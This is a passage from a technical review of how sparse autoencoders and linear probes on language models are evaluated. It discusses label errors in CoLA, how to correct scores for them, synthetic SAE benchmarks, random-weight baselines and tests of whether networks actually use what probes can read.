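Label error rates are hard to pin down, because checking a label requires a second opinion that may also be wrong. The best-documented case is CoLA, a set of English sentences labeled for acceptability, which Kantamneni and colleagues used as one of their 113 tasks. Checks of CoLA or of one of the books behind it have put the share of doubtful labels between 2% and 25%. An experimenter can correct a score for random label errors, but the result depends heavily on the assumed error rate. A measured accuracy of 72% becomes 73% if the rate is 2%, and 94% if it is 25%.

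### The CoLA relabelling

*Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) describes CoLA, a dataset of 10,657 example sentences from 23 linguistics publications. Linguists mark such sentences as acceptable or unacceptable to support an argument about grammar, and CoLA keeps the original author's judgment wherever possible.

Warstadt and colleagues checked the labels by asking five linguistics PhD students to judge 200 of the sentences. Most of the students disagreed with the label on 13% of them. About 2 of those 13 percentage points probably come from scanning errors, which can alter a sentence or drop the mark that shows it is unacceptable. Warstadt and colleagues attribute the rest to missing context or to differences in dialect between the author and the students.

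Kantamneni and colleagues found apparent errors in CoLA's labels using an SAE with about a million latents. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text and reached an AUC of 0.76. It also fired on some sentences labeled "grammatical", and when they read these, many looked ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". An ordinary logistic regression probe also picked out sentences like these, so finding them didn't require an SAE.

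They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B to judge 1,000 random CoLA sentences and took the majority verdict as the clean label. This label differed from CoLA's on 25% of the sentences.

Finally, they trained three classifiers on the original labels, using the single latent, 128 latents, or the full activation, and tested them against the models' majority on held-out sentences. Across all these sentences, each classifier was about 75% accurate, about the same as CoLA's own labels. On the sentences where CoLA and the models disagreed, the single latent did best, followed by the 128-latent probe, and the full-activation probe was well behind.

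This could mean that the latent tracks grammar while the larger probes learned CoLA's mistakes, or just that the latent fits CoLA's labels less closely. In a yes-or-no task, a classifier that contradicts CoLA on a disputed sentence must agree with the models, so a looser fit to CoLA can raise its score on those sentences. The table shows this with made-up accuracies for the latent and the ordinary probe, assuming a quarter of the sentences are disputed.

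| Classifier | Undisputed sentences | Disputed, against the models | All, against the models | All, against CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single latent | 80% | 60% | 75% | 70% |
| Ordinary probe | 90% | 30% | 75% | 85% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The ordinary probe is less accurate than a coin toss on the disputed sentences. Because the real classifiers were about equally accurate overall, the latent must have been less accurate than the others on the undisputed sentences, by about one point for every three points of its lead on the disputed ones. Even if the three models were always right, the latent would be no better than the ordinary probe at detecting ungrammatical sentences in general.

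### Are the three models right?

The students disagreed with CoLA's labels on 13% of sentences and the models on 25%, so these figures can't both be CoLA's error rate. If the two samples of sentences are comparable, the students would share the models' disagreement on at most 13% of all sentences. They would side with CoLA against the models on at least 12%, which is nearly half of the sentences where the models disagree with CoLA. Sampling error doesn't explain the gap, since the 95% interval for the students' figure is about 9% to 18%.

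The models' own errors could explain it. Suppose 13% of CoLA's labels are wrong and the models' majority is wrong on a share ε of sentences, independently of CoLA's errors. The two then disagree on

0.13 + ε − 2 × 0.13ε

of sentences, which equals 25% when ε is 16%. If each model is wrong 16% of the time independently, the majority is wrong about 7% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, it is wrong 16% of the time.

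There is some direct evidence of shared mistakes. Kantamneni and colleagues list the five sentences with a "grammatical" label on which the latent fired most strongly, and the models' majority judged all five ungrammatical. At least three of them have a defensible label:

- "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did" moves the verb phrase to the front of its clause. *VP-Preposing and Constituency “Paradox”* analyses this as an ordinary English construction, with "and arrive he did" as an example.
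- A sentence about Aphrodite ends in "and free the animals he will", which is the same construction.
- "I don't remember what all I said?" has a stray question mark, but Asinari, in *Multiple Wh-Quantifier Float in Dialectal English*, reports that some varieties of standard English allow "what all".

Linguistics books contain many constructions that are rare in everyday text, and language models may treat rare sentences as unacceptable. The three judges are language models and the latent comes from one, so their agreement with the latent on such sentences is weak evidence that CoLA's labels are wrong. Some labels clearly are wrong, though. CoLA marks "Rub the cloth on the baby torn" and "In front of them happen" as acceptable, and both are on the ordinary probe's list.

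A much larger human check, Sprouse and Almeida's *Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax* (2012), found fewer problems. It tested 469 judgments from a syntax textbook on 440 people with no training in linguistics, and the results differed from the textbook on at most 2% of the judgments. That book supplied 948 of CoLA's sentences, or 9%. The other sources may be less reliable, and the 2% figure doesn't include errors that CoLA's builders introduced by scanning. Pooling judgments from hundreds of participants also removes much of the individual variation that remains in a panel of five. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a quarter of CoLA's labels are wrong.

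Asking native speakers to judge the disputed sentences would settle more than adding more language models. The speakers would need to come from several dialect groups, see each sentence in a suitable context, and not know the labels from CoLA or the models.

### Error rates for other kinds of label

Kantamneni and colleagues relabelled only CoLA. Of the other 112 tasks, 21 have labels that show whether a text contains a two-word phrase, which a program can check almost perfectly. The labels for another 35 come from databases and publication records, such as Wikidata, newspaper archives and a sports reference site. Most of the rest use labels that people assigned or that came with the text.

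Northcutt and colleagues used the same mix of automatic flags and human review on ten widely used test sets and found an average label error rate of at least 3.3%. Their figures are lower bounds because reviewers checked only the labels that the classifier flagged.

| Labels | Who checked them | Share in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments in one syntax textbook | 440 people without training | at most 2% |
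| Star ratings of Amazon reviews | reviewers of flagged items | at least 3.9% |
| ImageNet, labelled by crowd workers | reviewers of flagged items | at least 5.8% |
| CoLA | majority of five linguistics students | 13% |
| CoLA | majority of three language models | 25% |

The Amazon figure matters most for probing, because all three task suites described earlier include Amazon reviews. A star rating records what the customer clicked, and some customers write a complaint but give five stars. The figure may not apply exactly to these suites, because each selects and groups the ratings differently.

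**Databases.** A database entry can be correct and still be the wrong label for a prompt. In the task on athletes, the whole prompt is a name, such as "Jimmy Butler", and the label records the sport of one person with that name. If the network associates the name with someone else, a probe that reads this association correctly can be marked wrong. Labels can also go out of date. One Wikidata task asks whether a person is alive, so some of its labels become wrong each year, and the probed model's training data may end at a different date from the database. Well-known people have more accurate records and are less likely to be confused with others of the same name, so these errors probably concentrate on obscure people, about whom the network has also learned least. That would violate the assumption that errors are random.

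**Language-model judges.** Checkervarty used GPT-4o to label the high-stakes conversations. For harmful replies and instruction-following, two language-model judges had to agree with each example's intended label, and Checkervarty checked 30% to 40% of these examples by hand. Requiring agreement can remove nearly all errors if errors in the three labels are independent. If each label has a 10% error rate, all three agree on 73% of examples, and only about 0.14% of those are wrong. The error rate rises to 1.2% if the two judges always make the same mistakes, and to 10% if all three labels do. Requiring agreement also tends to remove borderline examples, which makes the remaining ones easier to classify than real traffic.

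The choice of automatic labeller can change how well a probe does. Srey and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-8B to predict whether its answers to trivia and science questions were correct. They labelled the training answers by word overlap with a reference answer (ROUGE), with a model that scores factual consistency (AlignScore), and with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as a judge. Probes trained on the judge's labels consistently had the highest AUC, which is plausible given the flaws of word-overlap scores described earlier. But the study also used this judge as its default source of ground truth, and a probe trained on the judge's labels would have an advantage on any test set the judge labelled.

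**One label for a whole text.** A comment may be toxic because of a single insult. If an experimenter trains or tests a probe on every token and gives each one the comment's label, most of the positive labels are wrong. Suppose toxic comments have 100 tokens, of which 5 are toxic. Then 95% of the tokens marked positive are really negative, and by the AUC formula for label errors, a perfect detector of toxic tokens scores

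0.05 × 1 + 0.95/2 = 0.525

The calculation is too pessimistic for tokens that come after the insult, because their activations can carry information about it. One remedy is multiple-instance learning, which treats the text as a bag of tokens and assumes only that a positive bag contains at least one positive token.

### Labels that depend on a definition

Correcting a scanning error in CoLA restores what the author meant, but many of the other disputes about its labels have no single correct answer, because one side defines acceptability more strictly than the other. Warstadt and colleagues count "Kim persuaded it to rain" as unacceptable, although only its meaning is at fault. They leave out sentences that break rules taught at school, such as the rule against ending a sentence with a preposition, because linguists don't treat those rules as part of a speaker's grammar.

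CoLA's error rate therefore depends on what the labels are supposed to record. Probably 1% to 2% of them miscopy the published judgments, while about 13% may differ from the judgments of a panel of present-day speakers.

Truth probes have a similar problem with statements that are neither true nor false. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, measured how much the treatment of such statements affects a probe. They used 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Besides true and false statements, each domain had two kinds that were neither:

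- statements about invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"
- statements from fiction, such as one that places Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean

They also added random vectors with the same mean and variance as real activations. They first trained a multiple-instance learning probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they moved one of the other groups into the "true" class, retrained the probe on the same activations and counted how many of its predictions changed. The table shows the percentage of predictions on true statements in the test set that changed, pooled over the 16 models. The percentages are recalculated from the paper's counts because a few printed totals are wrong (the 9.0% appears as 8.2%).

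| Domain | Invented names counted as true | Fiction counted as true | Random vectors counted as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 4.9% | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| Medical treatments | 12.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| Word definitions | 40.6% | 9.0% | 7.3% |

For word definitions, most of the 40.6% were, surprisingly, changes from true to not true. After Dies and colleagues added invented definitions to the "true" class, 33% of the verdicts on genuinely true definitions changed this way. The new probe's direction was often nearly perpendicular to the old one.

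The distances between activations may explain this. In this domain, the average distance from true statements was 0.14 for false statements, 0.33 for invented ones and 1.41 for fictional ones. To group the invented statements with the true ones, the probe had to keep out false statements that lay even closer to the true ones, which required changing much of the old boundary. The fictional statements formed a separate cluster, so including them required a smaller change.

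Dies and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from familiarity, because the fictional places had probably appeared in the models' training data and the invented ones had not. The number of relabelled statements could also explain part of the difference. The word-definition set has 3,500 invented statements and only 2,469 true ones, so after relabelling, most of the "true" class was invented. But the medical set had similar numbers of invented and fictional statements (1,000 and 804), and relabelling the invented ones still changed ten times as many verdicts. Style is harder to rule out, because the letter patterns of the invented statements closely matched those of the true ones, while the fictional names looked different. Dies and colleagues reply that the domain with the largest difference in letter patterns didn't have the largest gap between activations.

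The result means that two reasonable definitions of "true" can produce very different probes from the same network. Experimenters can't correct for this with an error rate, because neither set of labels is wrong. They can state which definition they used and report the score under each plausible alternative.

### Correcting a score

When the labels do contain mistakes, an experimenter can estimate their effect and remove it. The simplest method assumes that every label has the same chance η of being wrong, whatever the item and whatever the probe's answer:

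1. Draw a random sample of the test items.
2. Have careful judges label them without seeing the original labels or the probe's answers.
3. Use the share of labels they overturn as η.
4. Solve the earlier formula for the true accuracy:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − η) / (1 − 2η)

For a measured accuracy of 72%, the corrected accuracy is 0.47/0.50, or 94%, if η is 0.25, and 0.59/0.74, or 80%, if η is 0.13. The same probe on the same test set can therefore look nearly perfect or mediocre, depending on whether the experimenter trusts the three language models or the five students.

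| η | Corrected accuracy, random errors | Possible range, any pattern of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 73% | 70–74% |
| 0.13 | 80% | 59–85% |
| 0.25 | 94% | 47–97% |

The last column doesn't assume that the label errors are independent of the probe's errors. By the earlier formula for any pattern of errors, the true accuracy is η below the measured accuracy if the probe repeats every label error, and η above it if the probe repeats none. With an η above 0.28, the formula that assumes independence would give this probe an accuracy of more than 100%, a sign that the estimate of η is too high or that the errors aren't independent.

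Putting 25% into the formula would also give a misleading answer for the CoLA latent. If a random quarter of the labels in each class were wrong, even a perfect latent would have a measured AUC of only 0.75. This latent's measured AUC was 0.76, although it agreed with the models' majority on only about 75% of sentences. So the disputed labels are very unlikely to be random errors. Either the latent shares some of CoLA's mistakes, or the models are wrong about many of the disputed sentences.

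The experimenter can avoid the assumption by using the checked sample. Suppose the judges check 200 items and overturn 26 labels (13%). If the probe was right on 21 of those 26 and repeated the mistake on 5, the wrong labels lowered its score by 21 − 5 = 16 items out of 200, or 8 points. Adding this to the 72% measured on the whole test set gives 80%, the same as the formula. If the probe had repeated 20 of the 26 mistakes, the correction would be (6 − 20)/200, or −7 points, and its true accuracy would be about 65%, but the formula would still have given 80%.

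Dropping the independence assumption barely reduces precision here. With 1,000 test items and 200 checked ones, the 95% interval is about 5 or 6 points either side of the estimate with either method. Scoring the probe on only the 200 checked items is about as precise. Adding the correction to the full test score is better when label errors are rarer, because the adjustment estimated from the checked sample is then small.

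AUC requires separate error rates for the two classes. With α and β again the shares of wrong labels among items labelled positive and negative, random errors within each class give

true AUC = (measured AUC − (α + β)/2) / (1 − α − β)

If both shares were 13%, the correction would raise the latent's score from 0.76 to 0.85. When positives are rare, a random sample contains few of them, so the judges should check a separate sample from each class.

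Applying the formula with a single η can't change which of two probes scores higher on one task, since it stretches both scores in the same way. The correction can change the ranking across a suite where error rates differ between tasks, and it restores SAE A's lead in the earlier two-task example. Checking 200 labels for each of 113 tasks would take 22,600 judgments, and more with several judges per item. It takes less work to check a small sample from each task first, then check more labels where errors are common or the SAEs' scores are close.

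### Finding the wrong labels

Correcting a score doesn't show which labels are wrong. To find them, an experimenter can divide the dataset into parts and predict the labels in each part with a classifier trained on all the others. Human reviewers then check the items where the classifier confidently contradicts the label.

Northcutt and colleagues used a version called confident learning, which sets a separate threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the classifier gives that class on items labeled with it. The method flags an item if the probability of a class other than its label exceeds that class's threshold. This keeps it from flagging too many items just because the classifier is generally unsure about one class. Reviewers confirmed about half of the flagged labels as errors.

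When label errors are rare, many of the labels flagged by a probe are usually correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a probe is right 90% of the time, independently of the label errors. Its predictions differ from 45 of the wrong labels and 95 of the correct ones, so only 32% of the flagged labels are errors. Replacing every flagged label with the probe's prediction would fix 45 errors but introduce 95, and would also give the probe a perfect score on the "cleaned" labels.

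Human review of the flagged items prevents that, but the scores still favour the probe that did the flagging. In this example, the reviewers fix 45 labels and miss the 5 wrong labels that match the probe's predictions. The probe then scores 90.5%, while an equally accurate probe with independent mistakes scores 89.6%, because it is marked wrong more often on the items that are still mislabelled.

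The advantage is much larger when the errors follow a pattern. In the earlier test set, annotators marked 100 harmless comments with swear words as toxic. A probe that learned the annotators' rule agrees with every label, so it flags nothing and keeps its score of 100%, whereas a probe that learned the real concept flags all 100 errors. The cleaned labels, and therefore which probe scores higher, depend on which probe the experimenter used for cleaning.

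Combining flags from several unrelated sources reduces this bias. A text classifier, a probe on a different network and disagreement among human annotators are likely to miss different errors. The three judges in the CoLA study were less independent of the latent because all three were language models. Reviewers should also see a random sample of unflagged items, mixed with the flagged ones so they can't tell which is which. The errors they find in that sample can be used to estimate how many the flags missed.

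## Can a probe score stand in for the truth about a network's features?

A probe score can only partly stand in for the truth about a network's features, even when the labels are correct and no confound reveals the answer. In tests on synthetic data, where the true features are known, SAEs whose latents matched those features more closely generally got higher probe scores. But on simple tasks, almost every SAE scored above 99%, even though its latents matched the true features only roughly. SAEs with random components also achieve well over half of a trained SAE's improvement over guessing. A probe score also doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

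### Concepts that combine several features

Gao and colleagues wrote that a major limitation of probe loss is that it relies on the assumption that human concepts match a network's features. Chanin gives a simple case where the two could differ. A network might have one feature for a capital L and another for a lowercase l, but none for the letter in general.

If a network splits a concept between two features, an SAE that captured both exactly would have no single latent for the concept. It would score much better at k = 2 than at k = 1, but so would an SAE that wrongly split one feature between two latents. We therefore can't tell from the improvement whether the split is in the network or only in the SAE.

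A linear probe can combine features with "and" or "or" by adding them up and setting a threshold, but it can't detect that exactly one of two features is present. For example, the task might be to tell whether a question and its answer are in different languages, when each is in either French or English. The network may have a clear feature for the language of the question and another for the language of the answer. If all four combinations are equally common, logistic regression on those two features sets both weights to zero and can only guess. Unless the network also has a separate feature for the mismatch, the probe will score poorly even though the activations contain all the information needed to answer.

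### A missing latent or missing information

An SAE can get a low score because it lacks a latent for the concept or because the network lacks the information. A probe on the full activation, trained and tested on the same examples, helps distinguish the two. If this probe scores well, the information is there and the SAE failed to put it in a few latents. If it also scores badly, the result is ambiguous for the same reasons as a low score on new data.

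Latents often go missing when an SAE is retrained, even though the network hasn't changed. Delisle and Tan cite a study by Paulo and Belrose in which two SAEs trained on Llama-3-8B from different random starts shared only 30% of their latents. Because the network was the same both times, a latent that appeared in only one run can't indicate a change in what the network represents. Delisle and Tan also cite later work by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that the spaces spanned by the latents largely recur even when individual latents don't.

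Synthetic data allow a more direct test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial activations from 16,384 known features in only 768 dimensions. Each activation is

a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero if the feature is absent) and b is a constant vector. The directions are random but pushed apart, so that each feature's closest neighbour has an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 with it. To make the data more realistic, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made some features far more common than others and let some tend to occur together. They also arranged 10,880 of the features in trees, where a feature such as "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is. About 34 features are active at a time.

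The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 latents because they expect real SAEs to have fewer latents than the network has features. They also trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features. The probes had a mean F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for Matryoshka, the best SAE design. The probes' accuracy of 99.98% is less impressive than it looks, because these features are present less than 1% of the time on average, and a probe that always predicted the feature was absent would be about 99% accurate.

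The gap in F1 shows that SAEs can miss information that a linear probe finds easily, but it also partly reflects how the two were scored. Each probe had labels and could set its own threshold, while a latent counted as detecting its feature whenever its value was above zero. The SAE figure is also an average over latents, each scored on the feature it matched best, rather than over a fixed list of features.

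Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the linear representation hypothesis. That follows for this dataset because every feature in it is linear by construction, but in a real network both could be part of the problem.

### Do better latents get better scores?

Chanin used the same synthetic data to check whether probe scores rank SAEs correctly. The test used 35 SAEs (five designs at seven sparsity levels) and 92 yes-or-no tasks, such as "is feature 1,347 present?". Some tasks involved one feature, and others combined two or three. Each task had up to 1,024 training and 3,000 test examples, split evenly between yes and no.

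Chanin uses two measures of how well an SAE recovered the true features. For the direction match, Chanin pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities between their directions. The firing match is the F1 between each latent's activity and the presence of its best-matching feature. A perfect SAE scores 1 on both.

The SAEs had room for only a quarter of the features, so Chanin assumed they learned roughly the 4,096 most common ones. Tasks on the rarer features served as controls, since a good measure of an SAE shouldn't depend on features the SAE doesn't have. The table shows the rank correlation between probe accuracy and direction match for probes on 1, 4 and 16 latents. A value of 1 would mean both measures rank the SAEs identically.

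| Features in the task | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Combination of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Combination of common and rare features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| One rare feature (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Combination of rare features (control) | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.48 means that, of two random SAEs, the one with the higher probe score is the better one about 67% of the time. At a correlation of 0.87, this rises to about 84%. These estimates are rough because there are only 35 SAEs, and the 95% interval for the 0.48 correlation is about 0.2 to 0.7.

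The correlations with the firing match were much weaker, from −0.22 to 0.52 on the same non-control tasks. Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either measure, which is a lenient test. A likely reason for the weaker correlations is that a probe sets its own threshold on each latent, so unlike the firing match, it doesn't penalise a latent that fires weakly when its feature is absent. The probe score is therefore not a reliable guide to whether a latent's activity can be read as a yes-or-no signal.

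The controls worked less well on other synthetic data. The correlation for single rare features rose to 0.73 when Chanin repeated the test on data where features fire 1.5 times as often, and to 0.67 on data where their strength varies more. Each figure comes from only nine SAEs, and including three deliberately damaged ones and a perfect one makes a high correlation easier to get. Still, Chanin's explanation is plausible: when a rare feature fires often enough, a probe can detect it through latents for other features that tend to occur with it. A good score on a concept therefore doesn't prove that the SAE has a latent for it.

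### Perfect scores from imperfect latents

On tasks with one common feature, almost every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate with 16 latents, but their direction matches ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Accuracies so close to the maximum could hardly separate a better SAE from a worse one, which probably explains why the correlation in the first row of the table falls to 0.49 at k = 16.

A small example shows how a perfect score can come from poor latents. Suppose two features, A and B, have perpendicular directions, and an SAE has one latent for the direction A + B and one for A − B. Each latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the feature it is matched to. If each feature has strength 1 when present, the latents take these values, up to a common factor. (The second latent is 0 instead of −1 when only B is present, because latents can't be negative.)

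| Features present | Latent for A + B | Latent for A − B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The sum is 2 whenever A is present and at most 1 otherwise, so a probe on the two latents detects A perfectly. A probe that can combine 16 latents has many more ways to undo this kind of mixing. Limiting the probe to one latent prevents that, but then a correct SAE scores lower on concepts like the letter L.

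Probe scores also depend only on the SAE's encoder, which determines when each latent fires, and not on its decoder, which holds the latents' directions. Chanin showed this on a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B by shuffling the decoder's directions among the latents. Probe accuracy with five latents went from 0.858 to 0.857, while the score on RAVEL, a benchmark that edits latents to change one fact about a city or person without changing others, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Probe scores can therefore track how well the latents' directions match the network's features only because ordinary training tends to improve the encoder and decoder together. A method that improved one without the other could make probe scores a poor guide to that match.

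### The limits of synthetic data

The synthetic results depend on assumptions about what real features are like. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some real features may not be linear. They also don't know how many features a language model has, or how strongly these overlap and occur together, and they warn that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

These choices can change the results considerably. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built simpler data with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, a closely related design, recovered 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most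 common features. Yet all four designs appeared to reconstruct the activations equally well, each explaining about 71% of the variance.

Synthetic data are better for finding a method's faults than for showing that it works. An SAE that fails when every feature is linear is unlikely to do better on a real network, which has the same difficulties and others. Success on synthetic data is weaker evidence of how a method will perform on a real network. The F1 of 0.974 shows that linear probes can work despite this much overlap between features, but the data were built with the linearity that the probes rely on.

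The correlations between probe scores and recovery show that the scores can rank SAEs fairly well under one set of assumptions, and that saturation can happen even with perfect labels. But we can't infer the correlation for a real language model from them. A human-labelled suite also has a real mismatch between concepts and features, which the synthetic tasks only imitate.

### SAEs with random parts

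For real networks, researchers can't compare latents with the truth, but they can check how well an SAE scores when it has had little chance to learn. Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions alongside ordinary SAEs:

- a frozen decoder, where the latents keep random directions and training adjusts only the encoder
- a frozen encoder, where each latent responds to a random direction in the activations and training adjusts only its threshold and the decoder
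- a soft-frozen decoder, where each latent's direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point

The table shows results, averaged over three training runs, for the BatchTopK design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 74,000 latents, of which 160 are active at a time. Causal editing is measured with the RAVEL benchmark.

| Version | Probe accuracy, k = 1 | Probe accuracy, k = 5 | Causal editing |
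|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise this as the baselines matching fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against the SAEs' 0.72 in sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 in causal editing. But the two baseline scores come from different baselines. The frozen decoder did best at probing but was far behind at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did best at editing but was behind at probing.

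"Match" is also too strong a word for the probing results alone. Across three network layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons at k = 1. In the other nine, three runs per version may have been too few to detect a difference.

The frozen-decoder version is a weak test of probe scores because a probe reads only the encoder's output, and this version's encoder is fully trainable. The frozen-encoder version is more relevant. At k = 1, it still kept 62% of the trained SAE's lead over guessing (0.138 out of 0.221).

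The soft-frozen decoder can partly align with real features. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that it can't align with them beyond chance, because they calculate that the probability of a given feature direction lying within the allowed range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That calculation rules out a close match but not a partial one. A latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can move to 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times the feature's direction. It then still meets the minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction, and its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6, within the range that ordinary SAEs reached in Chanin's synthetic test. However, partial alignment doesn't seem to explain much of the probe score. Raising the minimum from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the latent's possible similarity to the feature from 0.6 to 0.31, but it reduced probe accuracy only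 from 0.659 to 0.637.

Chanin's audit, which cites this work, includes a similar test but reaches a different conclusion. Chanin replaced a published SAE's weights with random ones and set the threshold so that the usual number of latents fired. Accuracy at k = 5 fell from 0.858 to 0.744. This drop of 0.114 is close to the 0.118 drop for the frozen encoder, although the two studies used different SAEs and somewhat different tasks. Chanin counts the result as a pass because the drop was many times larger than the reseed noise, but warns that a casual user could mistake the random SAE for a weak but meaningful one.

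Random latents do well because the activations already contain the information. A random direction picks up a little of it, and a large dictionary has many directions to choose from. The chosen latents help to predict the label on held-out examples, so their accuracy is not due to the selection bias that affects small datasets. Their directions can still be far from the feature's. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 74,000 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with a given direction.

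An accuracy of 0.72 should therefore be compared with the 0.64 that a frozen encoder reaches, rather than with 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines with every new SAE design and examining the gap on each metric separately. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

That distinction also limits their conclusion that TopK's good recovery on synthetic data doesn't carry over to real networks. They base this on frozen versions of TopK scoring about as well as trained ones in real networks. But if these scores can't prove that an SAE recovered the features, the small gap between trained and frozen versions isn't proof that TopK failed.

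Other common measures have a similar problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* randomised the language model rather than the SAEs. In many settings, SAEs trained on the random model scored similarly to SAEs trained on the trained model, both on reconstruction and on how well a language model could describe their latents.

### Readable information the network doesn't use

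Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether a network relies on what a probe reads. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the procedure: find the feature's direction with a linear probe, remove it from the activations, and measure how much the model's performance changes. For a probe with weights w, removing one direction means replacing the activation h with

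h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Now w·h′ is zero for every input, so the probe gives every input the same answer. The network continues computing from h′. According to Tiwari and colleagues, the 2021 study found that a probe's performance need not correlate with how much the task depends on the property.

The removal can be incomplete, because another probe may find the same property in a different direction. It can also damage other features. If another feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with w, the formula removes 36% of that feature's squared length. A change in behaviour might then come from the other feature.

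In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) ran a causal test on a task where the correct method is known. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the model needs to find the most recent bracket still open. Probes could also read two related quantities from the activations: the depth (the number of open brackets) and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure.

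On harder versions of the task, the depth probe's predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67, but removing the directions it read didn't reduce accuracy. Removing a few distance directions also had almost no effect, while removing the same number of random directions did substantial damage. By contrast, blocking the model's attention to the matching open bracket cut its accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for blocking attention to a random position.

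The model may carry depth and distance without using them, but further interventions by Sharma and colleagues suggested that the same directions help compute where the model attends. The model may therefore need this information but still perform the task when one copy is removed. The models were also tiny, with two layers and one attention head each, and the task depends on finding a single matching token.

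A probe score, whether high or low, doesn't reliably show whether a network uses the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, changing the activations at image positions containing objects could change the model's answer, although probes could read the total count from those activations only weakly. In the final layer, probes could read the count well from the same positions, but changing the activations had no effect, possibly because the information had already moved to the position that produces the answer. A test at one layer and position therefore can't show whether the network uses a feature elsewhere.

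Comparing a probe's weights with an SAE's latents also doesn't establish whether the probe's score reflects the network's features. In the truth-probe experiment described earlier, Tiwari and colleagues found that removing latents that only the probe used shifted the probe's output by 24%. Removing latents that the model also used shifted it by only 5% but changed more of the model's answers.

Part of the problem was that the ranking used only directions. A latent can line up well with the probe and still contribute little because it rarely fires. Removing 16 latents chosen by both alignment and activity changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best-aligned latents. So a probe can help find latents that matter, but the intervention is still needed to check them.

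### When a probe is enough

A probe that flags harmful requests only needs to predict correctly, and a probe on the full activation has clear advantages over an SAE for this. The probe did better in the synthetic test, and Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent advantage for SAE latents on real tasks. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers have also used directions found by probes to steer models, so at least some of those directions affect behaviour.

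Probes also take little compute to train. A probe on one layer of Gemma-2-2B has 2,305 parameters, while each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained on that model has about 340 million weights and took roughly 12 hours on a high-end GPU. But a probe needs a labelled dataset for each concept, whereas an SAE needs no labels, can serve many concepts, and may reveal one that nobody thought to label.

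Even when prediction is the only aim, it may matter whether the network uses what the probe reads. On bracket strings longer or deeper than those in training, the depth and distance probes became much less accurate, doing worse than always guessing the average. The model's accuracy and its attention to the matching bracket both stayed almost perfect.

Sharma and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simple grammar task, matching a verb to its subject. A probe for whether the subject was singular or plural, which the task requires, stayed at least 99% accurate on unfamiliar sentences, while a probe for the number of distracting nouns, which the task doesn't require, failed on them. Two tasks with tiny models can't establish a general rule, but they suggest preferring probes for information the network needs, because a probe is more likely to keep working on new inputs if the network itself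 has to keep that information accurate.
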